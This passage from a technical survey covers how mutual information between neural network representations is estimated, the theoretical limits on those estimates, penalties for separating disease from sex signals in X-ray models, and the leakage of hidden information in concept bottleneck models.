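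Funke and colleagues' results fit this account. The penalty failed in their linear example, which required zero mutual information and so amounted to an infinite weight. It also failed in an artificial classification task, where they weighted it 100 times as heavily as the classification error. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and estimators also differed from those in the benchmark.

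Imperfect estimation may also have helped. MINE's critic tends to underestimate mutual information, which could let the encoder satisfy the penalty while the parts still shared the information needed to predict the labels. But if the critic had underestimated it by too much, information about sex would have remained in $z_1$, and a separate probe found almost none there. Training a new critic on the finished representation could test this explanation. If the parts are accurate, they should still share about 0.49 nats on the correlated training images and almost nothing on uncorrelated images.

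### When the labels never disagree

Suppose every man in the training set has an effusion and no woman does. The effusion and sex labels are then identical. Swapping their names would leave the data unchanged, so no training method could learn from the labels which signal is effusion and which is sex. Both parts could encode sex, and both classifiers would still be perfect on the training set.

Conditioning doesn't help, because fixing one label also fixes the other. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ both contain only the patient's sex, neither varies within a group, and the CMI is zero. The CMI is also zero in the correct solution, where one part contains only effusion and the other only sex, so the penalty is the same for both solutions.

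The same collapse occurs in the linear example when the correlation is 1. Knowing either quantity then leaves both readings with a variance of 0.1, so the two conditions reduce to one, $ac + bd = 0$. The solution $z_1=x_1$, $z_2=x_2$ satisfies it, but so does $z_1=x_1+x_2$, $z_2=x_1-x_2$, which mixes the readings completely.

Separating effusion from sex then requires new information, such as X-rays of women with an effusion and men without one, or outside knowledge of which parts of the image show the disease. More images in which all of the men and none of the women have an effusion would not help. If the two labels agree in 99% of images, a hospital needs about 2,000 images to get 20 in which they differ, unless it deliberately searches for such patients.

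## How far can mutual information be measured in high-dimensional activations?

Penalizing the information that two sets of activations share, and checking whether the penalty worked, both require an estimate of their mutual information (MI). For vectors as long as a typical layer's activations, MI is hard to estimate and may be infinite.

### Bins and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator divides the range of each activation into bins, counts the images in each combination of bins, and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula for MI. With ten bins per entry, two parts with two entries each have $10^4$ combinations together, so 100,000 images would average ten per combination. Two parts with 512 entries each have $10^{1024}$. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give the general rule that an accurate estimate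 needs far more than $(A/a)^d$ samples, where $A$ is the range of each entry, $a$ is the size of the smallest features in the density, and $d$ is the total number of entries.

With too few images, almost every image has its own combination of bins. If no two of the $N$ images have the same bins for either part, each part seems to take $N$ equally likely values, each paired with exactly one value of the other part. The estimated mutual information is then $\ln N$, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 images, whether or not the parts are related.

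KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, replaces the fixed bins with neighbourhoods that adapt to the data:

1. For each image, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting two images as close only if they are close in both $z_1$ and $z_2$.
2. Count the images within that distance in $z_1$ alone, $n_1$, and in $z_2$ alone, $n_2$.
3. Average over all images:

$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \big\langle \psi(n_1+1) + \psi(n_2+1) \big\rangle$$

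Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the parts are strongly dependent, neighbours in $z_1$ are mostly neighbours in $z_2$ too, so the counts are small and the estimate is large. The counts cannot fall below $k-1$, so with $k=1$ the estimate cannot exceed about $\ln N + 0.58$.

KSG assumes that the density hardly changes within a neighbourhood. This is reasonable with few entries and many images, but in high dimensions no image has close neighbours. Among 10,000 points with 1,024 independent Gaussian entries, a point's nearest neighbour is typically more than 90% as far away as an average point. Averaging over such a large neighbourhood hides the dependence. Foresti and colleagues tested KSG on 100,000 samples of Gaussian data in which each matching pair of entries shared 2 nats. With eight entries per part, the estimate was 8.9 nats, while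 the true value was 16. With 64 entries per part, the true value rose to 128 nats but the estimate fell to 5.0.

### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

A better algorithm can't remove the need for data altogether, as McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ independent pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ and returns a number $B$, with the guarantee that, whatever the distribution of the pairs, $B$ is no larger than the true MI with probability at least 99%. Then for every distribution, and any $N$ of at least 50,

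$$B \le 2\ln N + 5$$

with probability at least 96%. The theorem applies only to lower bounds that hold with high confidence and for every distribution. It does not limit an estimator that comes without a guarantee, or one that assumes the data are Gaussian.

The proof constructs a decoy, a second distribution with limited MI that looks the same in a sample of size $N$. A simplified version has four steps:

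1. Draw $M = 17N^2$ pairs from the true distribution, and imagine a population that consists of only these pairs, all equally likely.
2. The MI in this population is at most $\ln M$, because a variable with $M$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\ln M$.
3. Draw $N$ pairs from the population. The chance of drawing any pair twice is below 3%. If there are no repeats, the sample is indistinguishable from $N$ fresh draws from the true distribution.
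4. The guarantee also covers the decoy, where $B$ exceeds $\ln M$ at most 1% of the time. On the true distribution, $B$ can therefore exceed $\ln M$ at most about 4% of the time.

Since $\ln M = 2\ln N + 2.8$, this stays within the stated limit. McAllester and Stratos alter only the rarest values of the distribution, which gives a slightly larger constant.

For a sense of scale, take two parts with 512 Gaussian entries each, where each entry of one part has a correlation of 0.5 with its partner in the other and is independent of the rest. Their MI is

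$$-\tfrac{512}{2}\ln(1-0.5^2) = 73.6 \text{ nats}$$

A million samples could guarantee at most 32.6 nats. We would need at least $8\times10^{14}$ samples to guarantee all 73.6. McAllester and Stratos also consider someone who knows the joint distribution exactly but can only sample from the distributions of the separate parts. With $N$ samples, that person could guarantee at most $\ln N$ nats, so 73.6 nats would require $e^{73.6}\approx10^{32}$ samples.

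If we assume that the data are Gaussian and know which entries are paired, ten thousand samples determine the 512 correlations well enough to estimate the same total mutual information to within about 0.1 nats. The enormous sample sizes are needed because a general estimator must allow for every possible distribution.

The theorem contradicts a result in the paper that introduced MINE, the critic-based estimator. Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos trace the claim to a misapplied inequality and find that the corrected bound grows exponentially with the range of the critic's outputs.

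### InfoNCE and the size of the batch

The ceiling on InfoNCE, another widely used estimator, has a different cause. Its critic $T$ scores each $z_1$ in a batch of $b$ images against every $z_2$ in the batch:

$$\hat I = \frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b \ln\frac{e^{T(z_1^{(i)},z_2^{(i)})}}{\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^b e^{T(z_1^{(i)},z_2^{(j)})}}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction cannot exceed the batch size $b$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln b$. With batches of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, however many batches are used. Doubling the batch size raises the limit by only 0.69 nats but quadruples the number of comparisons.

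McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on 128 pairs of Gaussian entries, training each on 3,000 fresh batches of 128 samples. When the true MI was 106 nats, InfoNCE returned 4.85, the maximum possible for that batch size, and MINE returned about 35. MINE has no such limit, but its estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound. A guaranteed lower bound computed from all 384,000 samples would almost never exceed 31 nats. They tuned each method to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known MI, so the results overstate how well the methods would perform when the MI is unknown.

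Their own estimator returned 104 nats. It fits one probability model to $z_1$ alone and another to $z_1$ given $z_2$, then subtracts the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy and can be estimated well from a modest sample, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI. The method worked well here partly because simple models suited the data.

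### When the true value is infinite

An ordinary trained network adds no noise, so the same input always produces the same activations. This can make the MI between a continuous input and the activations infinite. Suppose the input is a number $X$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a unit copies it. The activation then determines $X$ exactly. If we sort the activation into $m$ equal bins, the MI is $\ln m$, which is 2.3 nats for 10 bins and 4.6 for 100. It grows without limit as the bins shrink.

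Adding noise to the activation also makes the answer finite. For noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, Foresti and colleagues derive

$$I = \varepsilon - \ln(2\varepsilon)$$

This gives 1.7 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 6.2 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The network is the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of noise largely determines the result. Similarly, if the activations double in size during training while the bin width stays fixed, the binned estimate for the copying unit rises by 0.69 nats, although the unit has gained no information about the input.

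A binary label such as sex shares at most one bit with any representation, but the MI between two parts of a split representation can be infinite. For example, suppose $z_1$ is the effusion label plus a millionth of the image's brightness, and $z_2$ is the brightness. Rescaling does not change MI, so the faint trace of brightness in $z_1$ contributes as much as a strong one would, and the MI between the two parts is infinite. Without noise, a penalty on MI therefore acts only on the dependence its estimator can detect, and the estimator may well miss a trace this faint.

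Adding noise during training would make mutual information well defined, but it can change the value drastically. Foresti and colleagues give the example of two Gaussian variables with a correlation of $1-10^{-9}$, whose mutual information is 10 nats. Adding independent noise to both, with a standard deviation 3% as large as theirs, reduces this to about 3 nats.

Numerical precision also limits these measurements. A correlation of $1-10^{-6}$ corresponds to 6.6 nats and is barely distinguishable from 1 in single precision. Foresti and colleagues suggest that this may be why estimates level off even on simple Gaussian data with few entries.

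### Showing that two parts share almost nothing

The $\ln N$ ceiling makes a large MI hard to measure. In the X-ray example, two accurate parts need to share only 0.49 nats, far below the ceiling for any realistic dataset. To verify that a penalty has worked, we need an upper bound on the MI that shows the parts share little more than this.

A finite sample also cannot give a guaranteed upper bound on MI. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are continuous and independent, so their MI is zero. Draw $M$ pairs from their distribution and treat those pairs as the whole population. Each value of $z_1$ now occurs with exactly one value of $z_2$, so the MI is $\ln M$. If $M$ is much larger than $N^2$, a sample of $N$ pairs from this population will almost certainly contain no repeats, so we cannot distinguish it from a sample of the original distribution. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite upper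 bound computed from the sample can hold for every distribution.

The argument also applies to labels. If no two patients in the decoy population have the same activations, the activations determine each patient's sex, even if the sample contains no pattern that a classifier could learn. McAllester and Stratos make a related point about entropy. To prove that $z_2$ carries little information about $z_1$, we would have to show that $z_1$ is unpredictable given $z_2$, but we can't rule out that a much better model could predict it. Encrypted text, for instance, looks random without the key.

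A low estimate from a critic may only mean that the critic had too little data, although researchers take it as a sign of independence. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-entry vectors that always shared 4 bits, or 2.8 nats. Either 10, 100 or 500 hidden variables carried this information, and random neural networks transformed them into the full vectors. With 10 hidden variables, InfoNCE recovered about 4 bits. With 100, it recovered only part of the information from around 100,000 samples, and with 500 its estimate remained far below the true value. When there were too few samples to detect the dependence, the estimates were close to zero.

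A nearest-neighbour estimator called WKL failed more completely in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues. They paired photographs so that the two images shared a known amount of information about their class, and reduced each photograph to 16 features. WKL's error matched the true MI at each level, rising from 0.00 nats when the true MI was zero to 2.30 when it was 2.3. An estimator that always returned zero would make the same errors, so testing WKL only on independent images would not have revealed the problem.

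Estimates can also be too high. Even when two 512-dimensional Gaussian vectors are independent, 10,000 samples will contain many small chance correlations. Putting the full sample correlation matrix into the Gaussian formula then gives an MI of about 13 nats, although the true value is zero. Shuffling the $z_2$ vectors among the images and repeating the estimate shows how large this error is.

Shuffling can't reveal a dependence that the estimator misses. To test for this, a researcher could add a faint, known signal of sex to $z_1$ and check whether the estimate rises. This would identify a critic that is too weak to detect anything, but a critic that detects the added signal might still miss one that the network encodes in another form.

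### Estimators that assume some structure

The theorem allows accurate estimates when the data have helpful structure, for example when the two vectors are long but related through only a few hidden variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of hidden variables, $K_Z$, then matters more than the length of the vectors. Their critic maps each vector to a short embedding and compares the two embeddings, so it can discard most of what each vector contains.

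In a Gaussian version of the problem, with a total MI of $I$ spread evenly over $K_Z$ hidden variables, the number of samples needed to detect any dependence grows roughly as $K_Z^2/I$. The growth is quadratic because adding hidden variables makes the search harder and also leaves less information in each. For 4 bits, the calculated threshold is about one sample for 10 hidden variables, 550 for 100, and 18,000 for 500. These thresholds are optimistic, and they apply only to detecting that the MI is not zero. Estimating it accurately takes more data, and 100,000 samples were not enough with 500 hidden variables.

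Abdelaleem and colleagues turn this into a procedure with its own checks:

1. Train the critic and track its estimate on held-out data, which rises at first and then falls as the critic overfits.
2. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
3. Lengthen the embeddings until the recorded estimate stops rising.
4. Repeat on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimates change roughly in a straight line, extrapolate to an infinite sample. Otherwise, report that the estimation failed.

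With 10 hidden variables, the procedure recovered nearly all of the 4 bits of mutual information from 256 pairs of 500-entry vectors. A second test used pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only the identity of the digit, so their mutual information was 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs of these 784-pixel images, the procedure estimated 3.13 bits, with an error of 0.12.

In Abdelaleem and colleagues' experiments, the procedure never significantly overestimated MI, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern. That is reasonable for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting a false relationship, but an underestimate is the more dangerous error for someone checking that a representation no longer encodes sex. The fourth step may not catch it. If even the full dataset is below the detection threshold, every fraction could give an estimate near zero, and the results would still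 lie on a straight line.

#### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms a vector invertibly, usually into one with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Transforming each part with its own flow leaves their MI unchanged. If the two transformed parts are also jointly Gaussian, their covariances give the answer:

$$I = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}{\det\Sigma_{12}}$$

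where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices of the transformed parts and $\Sigma_{12}$ is that of the two together. Two parts can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian, though. Suppose $z_1$ is a single Gaussian number and $z_2$ is the same number with its sign chosen by a coin toss. Both are already Gaussian, so flows trained only to make each part Gaussian can leave them as they are. Their covariance is zero, so the formula gives zero, although the two numbers always have the same absolute value. More flexible descriptions of the relationship reduce this risk but make the MI harder to calculate. Flows also keep every dimension of the data, so Abdelaleem and colleagues expect them to need as many samples as any method that works with the full vectors.

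#### Diffusion models

Diffusion-based estimators start from the idea that if $z_2$ carries information about $z_1$, it should help to remove noise from $z_1$. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to $z_1$, and a network learns the *score*, the direction in which the noisy vector becomes more probable. It learns one version with access to $z_2$ and one without. The MI is approximately the squared difference between the two, added up over all noise levels:

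$$I(z_1;z_2) \approx \int_0^T \frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s(z_t,t \mid z_2) - s(z_t,t)\big\|^2\,dt$$

where $z_t$ is $z_1$ with the noise of time $t$ and $g(t)$ sets how fast the noise increases. This estimator is called MINDE-C. A variant, MINDE-J, models the two parts jointly. Neither has a built-in ceiling at $\ln N$. Foresti and colleagues show that, if the scores change smoothly, the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows about linearly with the length of $z_1$. Strong dependence between individual entries makes the scores change abruptly, and so do distributions with sharp edges.

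### No estimator wins everywhere

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and diffusion estimators on data with known MI, but did not test flows as estimators. The table gives average estimates, in nats, over ten runs on artificial data. The uniform data are the Gaussian data after each entry is transformed separately to have a flat distribution, which leaves the MI unchanged.

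| Data | Entries per part | Samples | True MI | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 100,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 100,000 | 8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 100 | 8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 360.2 |
| Gaussian | 64 | 100,000 | 128 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 99.6 |
| Uniform | 64 | 100,000 | 128 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 50.1 |

MINDE-C was the only one of these four estimators to come close to 128 nats, but with 100 samples it overestimated a true value of 8 nats by a factor of 45. Its estimate for the uniform data was also only half its estimate for the Gaussian data, although the dependence was the same. InfoNCE reached at most 6.24 nats, as expected with a batch size of 512, because its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

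The shape of the dependence also affects which estimator is more accurate. With one to three entries per part, 10,000 samples and a true MI of 5 nats, the average error on Gaussian data was 0.30 for MINE and 0.83 for KSG. On a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the error was 0.50 for MINE and 0.11 for KSG. KSG also takes much less compute, and for two-entry parts like those of Müller and Berens, it would be a useful check on a neural critic.

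The tests whose data most resembled network activations used features from an image classifier. With 16 features per photograph and a true MI of up to 2.3 nats, KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats and MINE to within 0.02. MINDE-J estimated about 4 nats for independent photographs, where the true MI is zero. With 512 features, MINE and InfoNCE were still accurate to within 0.05 nats, while both diffusion estimators failed numerically and KSG did not finish in the time allowed. Critic-based estimators such as MINE and InfoNCE can therefore remain accurate with many features when the shared information is small and easy to extract.

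These features were a favourable case, because the network that produced them had learned to distinguish the classes that the paired photographs shared. On raw images of digits that shared 5 nats through their brightness, MINE was off by 2.3 nats and MINDE-C by 0.9. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data before estimating, even with neural methods. By the data processing inequality, compression can remove shared information but cannot add it, so an accurate low estimate for compressed activations does not show that the full activations share little.

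### Information that a stated class of probes can use

Since nobody can certify that a representation contains no information about sex, a more practical goal is to show that a particular kind of probe could not extract it. *Usable information* measures this. For a class $\mathcal{V}$ of probes, such as all linear classifiers, it is the amount by which the best probe in the class reduces uncertainty about the label $s$:

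$$I_{\mathcal V}(z \to s) = H(s) - \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(s \mid z)\big]$$

If the class contains every possible function, this is ordinary MI. A smaller class usually gives a lower value. In the earlier example where women have $z=0$ and men have $z=1$ or $z=-1$ equally often, a linear probe can use none of the 0.69 nats of information about sex, while a probe that also takes $z^2$ as an input can use all of it.

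Unlike MI, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. A layer that squares $z$ raises the linearly usable information from zero to 0.69 nats, although it adds no new information. Usable information is closer than MI to what people usually mean when they say that a later layer "represents" a property better than an earlier one.

Usable information also allows something like an upper bound, provided that training finds the best-fitting probe in the class. Subtracting the probe's training error from $H(s)$ gives an estimate that is too high on average, because fitting chance patterns in the training data lowers that error. Subtracting its error on fresh data gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the probe is not quite the best one for the whole population. Logistic regression meets the condition because its training error has no local minima where training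 could get stuck. A neural probe may get stuck, and then even its training error may be too high to give an upper bound.

Suppose a 512-entry representation contains no linearly usable information about sex, and men and women are equally common. With 10,000 training images, one estimate would be about 0.026 nats above zero and the other about 0.026 nats below. This error is not negligible, because a probe that is right 61% of the time also extracts about 0.026 nats. With 100,000 images, the error shrinks to 0.0026 nats, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%.

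The result does not cover probes outside the class, such as the small nonlinear network that recovered sex in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Showing that a network's later layers cannot use a nuisance signal requires a class that includes everything those layers could compute from the activations.

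## Should a layer of named concepts carry nothing but those concepts?

The later layers of an ordinary network can use anything in the activations they receive. A *concept bottleneck model*, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives them only a list of named concepts. A concept encoder turns the input into one score per concept, and a label predictor, often a single linear layer, computes the label from those scores. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the label might be the severity of arthritis. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer, and the usual loss combines both kinds of error:

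$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_j \mathcal{L}_j$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the error for concept $j$.

People can read the scores as the reasons for a diagnosis and correct any score that is wrong. If the encoder gives bone spurs a score of 0.2 but a radiologist sees one, she sets the score to 1 and the label predictor recalculates the severity. Some models use unbounded scores, where "present" has no fixed value. In those models, users set the score to the 95th percentile of its observed values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent" (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*).

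Both uses assume that each score contains information only about its own concept. But the loss trains each score to predict its concept without penalising it for containing other information.

### Information hidden in a score

Suppose a model has to diagnose heart failure from a single concept, pleural effusion. Half the patients have an effusion, heart failure causes half of the effusions, and nobody without an effusion has heart failure. The encoder could give effusions caused by heart failure a score of 0.9 and all other effusions 0.7. Both scores count as "present", so the concept predictions are perfect. But a label predictor with a threshold at 0.8 can use the difference between the scores to diagnose heart failure perfectly. Given only the true concept label, it could do no better than chance on patients with an effusion.

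A much smaller gap would be enough. Using 0.99 for some of these patients and 0.98 for the others, instead of 0.99 for all of them, raises their average concept error by only 0.005 nats but can lower the diagnostic error by 0.69 nats. Training the two parts of the model together therefore favours such a code.

The code also makes corrections unreliable, because even an accurate correction overwrites the information about the effusion's cause. If a radiologist confirms an effusion caused by an infection, the score goes from 0.7 to 1, which is above the threshold, and the model wrongly diagnoses heart failure.

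Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it would remove this particular signal. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that still found leakage with rounded scores, though it was weaker. When a model has many concepts, the pattern of its mistakes can carry information too.

A concept's score can also contain information about other concepts on the list. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) constructs an extreme case with five concepts. In the "pure" version, a score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the "impure" version, each range was divided into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any one score showed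 which of the five concepts were present. Several standard measures of disentanglement were almost identical for the two versions.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ provide about the label $y$ once the true concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the heart-failure example, the first term is 0.5 bits, because half the patients have an effusion and there is one bit of uncertainty about each of them. The second term is zero, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

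To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They then subtract the second classifier's cross-entropy on new data from the first's. Before subtracting, they rescale each classifier's confidence to match its actual accuracy, since overconfident mistakes would distort the result. Like McAllester and Stratos's estimator, this is a difference between two cross-entropies, so it is not a bound.

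Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features per example. Some features determined the true concepts, and others supplied the leaked information. Moving features from the second group to the first should lower the leakage estimate, and it did so most consistently when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. The test did not check whether the estimates were the right size. In a preliminary experiment with trained bottleneck models, leakage fell as the weight $\lambda$ on the concept errors rose.

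Their definition covers only *task leakage*, meaning information about the label that the true concepts do not supply. It would give zero for the impure scores above, because they depend only on the five true concepts. *Inter-concept leakage* needs a separate measure. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train a small network to predict each concept $j$ from the score for concept $i$. They compare its AUROC with the AUROC achievable from the true label for $i$, to account for real correlations between the concepts. Their *oracle impurity score* combines the differences over all pairs on a scale from 0% to 100%. The pure scores got 4.7% and the impure ones 22.6%.

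Other researchers measure task leakage by subtracting $I(c_i;y)$ from $I(\hat c_i;y)$. This can miss leakage when the concept predictions are poor, because a concept's predicted score may lose as much information about that concept as it gains from elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this kind of measure for four designs. A standard bottleneck model had task leakage of 0.052 and inter-concept leakage of 0.012, while an energy-based model had 0.002 and 0.000. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low leakage is not evidence that its decisions depend on those concepts.

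### Pulling each score towards a fixed value

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty in what they call a *minimal concept bottleneck model*. The encoder computes a value $f_j(x)$ for each concept and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to get the score $z_j$. For yes-or-no concepts, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\sum_j\mathcal{L}_j + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\big(f_j(x)-3s_j\big)^2$$

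where $s_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The last term pulls every image with the concept towards 3 and every image without it towards −3. If the encoder reached these values exactly, the score would contain nothing but the concept and noise.

The penalty bounds the information about the image that remains in each concept's score once the concept is known. This information, $I(z_j;x\mid c_j)$, is at most the average of $\frac12(f_j(x)-3s_j)^2$, in nats. Unlike vCLUB, this average stays an upper bound throughout training, because the designers choose the noise and so know the distribution of $z_j$ for each image.

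The noise limits the trick with small gaps. The sigmoid function turns the unbounded value $z_j$ into a probability, and scores of 0.99 and 0.98 correspond to $z_j$ values of 4.6 and 3.9. With noise of standard deviation 1, a label predictor could tell them apart only 64% of the time. Widening the gap would help but also raise the penalty.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties from the list of concepts and checked whether the scores still carried information about them. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld property from the concept labels and another to predict it from the labels and scores together. The table gives the share of the initial uncertainty about the property that the scores removed beyond what the labels removed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties. The other datasets contain photographs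 of everyday subjects (CIFAR-10), birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2).

| Dataset | Nuisance, ordinary bottleneck (%) | Nuisance, weak penalty (%) | Nuisance, strong penalty (%) | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck (%) | Accuracy, weak penalty (%) | Accuracy, strong penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
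| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, the concepts predict the label poorly. The ordinary model was still almost perfect, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage, and anyone who read its concept scores as the reasons for its predictions would have been badly misled. Two other designs that pass only discrete concept values to the label predictor scored about 24% and 30%, close to the results with the strong penalty.

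The ordinary bottleneck also kept information that was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, its scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the label. Even the weak penalty reduced that figure to zero.

On photographs, however, the penalty removed much less nuisance information, which fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% in CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that the encoder got about 15% of the concept values wrong, and the pattern of errors over 64 concepts can reveal other properties of the image. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all nuisance information remains difficult for such varied data. The penalty had little effect on concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds at the strongest setting.

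Correcting concepts also worked better with the penalty on CIFAR-10 and CUB. In the ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, as in the heart-failure example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw the same problem on drawings of simple shapes. Random corrections made a model with unbounded scores less accurate but made a similar model with scores between 0 and 1 more accurate. The second model also had a lower impurity score.

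### A separate channel for everything else

Another approach keeps the concept scores clean and gives the label predictor a second vector, the *residual*, for anything missing from the list. The risk is that the residual also encodes the listed concepts, and that the label predictor then ignores the scores. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways to prevent this:

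- *whitening*, which transforms the scores and residual together so that all their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance;
- a penalty on the squared correlations between the scores and the residual;
- a penalty on their mutual information, estimated with CLUB.

During training, the label predictor received the true concepts, and its errors adjusted only the residual. Those errors therefore did not push the concept scores to encode information beyond the concepts.

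They then tested each model with its own predicted concepts, with the true concepts, and with the concepts of another image chosen at random. If a model relies on its concepts, random ones should ruin its accuracy. In CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories, such as fish or trees, with five classes in each. In CUB, the listed attributes were enough to identify the species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

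| Model | CIFAR-100, predicted concepts | CIFAR-100, true concepts | CIFAR-100, random concepts | CUB, predicted concepts | CUB, true concepts | CUB, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | 75 | 99 | 2 |
| Residual, no penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 79 | 93 | 75 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 79 | 94 | 61 |
| Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 79 | 96 | 60 |
| Mutual information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 76 | 96 | 19 |

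Without a penalty, the CIFAR-100 model relied little on its concepts, since replacing them with random ones lowered its accuracy by only one point. Replacing them with the true concepts raised its accuracy by 12 points, so anyone who tested only correct interventions would have concluded that the model used its concepts properly.

The mutual information penalty changed this without reducing ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100. A residual that is independent of the category can still separate the classes within it. For example, the same residual might mean "trout" when the category is fish and "maple" when it is trees. A random category is right one time in 20, so if the residual were fully independent, we would expect about 4% accuracy with random concepts. The actual accuracy was 8%, which suggests that some leakage remained.

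Whitening and the correlation penalty can miss nonlinear relationships, which may explain why they had so little effect. The correlation penalty may also have a simpler flaw, because its printed formula leaves out the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Omitting the diagonal makes sense when a set of features is compared with itself, but here the diagonal pairs concepts with the residual entries in the same positions. If the code follows the formula, the residual could copy those concepts without a penalty.

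On knee X-rays, where the concepts were also nearly sufficient, the mutual information penalty raised accuracy from 78% to 94% when the models were given the true concepts, but lowered it from 72% to 67% when they used their own predicted concepts. The penalty also lowered accuracy by three points on a version of CUB with noisy concept labels, where it made the model rely on unreliable concepts.

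Zabounidis and colleagues also tested whether estimated mutual information could predict how accurate a model would be when given the true concepts. On CIFAR-100, with residuals of 8 to 32 entries, mutual information accounted for 79–88% of the variation in accuracy between models, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. The result was less clear with small residuals, and correlation was often the better predictor on CUB.

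A residual may be independent of the concepts and still determine most of a model's predictions. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its residual by replacing it with one that does not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They also add a loss term that penalises differences between the two predictions, and report that this term makes models easier to interpret and correct.

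A model can rely heavily on a residual even when no concepts are missing, as Debot and Marra also show. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but a linear predictor cannot compute it from them, so the model will use the residual. A more flexible predictor would need the residual less, but its calculation would be harder for people to follow.

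Some models use the extra channel selectively. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an example from tests on pictures of clothing. The channel's output for "trouser" was nearly constant, because the listed concepts were already enough to identify trousers. Its outputs for "shirt" and "T-shirt", which those concepts could not distinguish, varied much more.

### The case for leakage

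*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Few concept lists are complete, so the image usually contains information about the label that the concepts lack ($I(y;x\mid c)>0$). A model that discards this information will be less accurate. The paper also argues that critics who call leaky models less interpretable rarely give a testable definition of interpretability.

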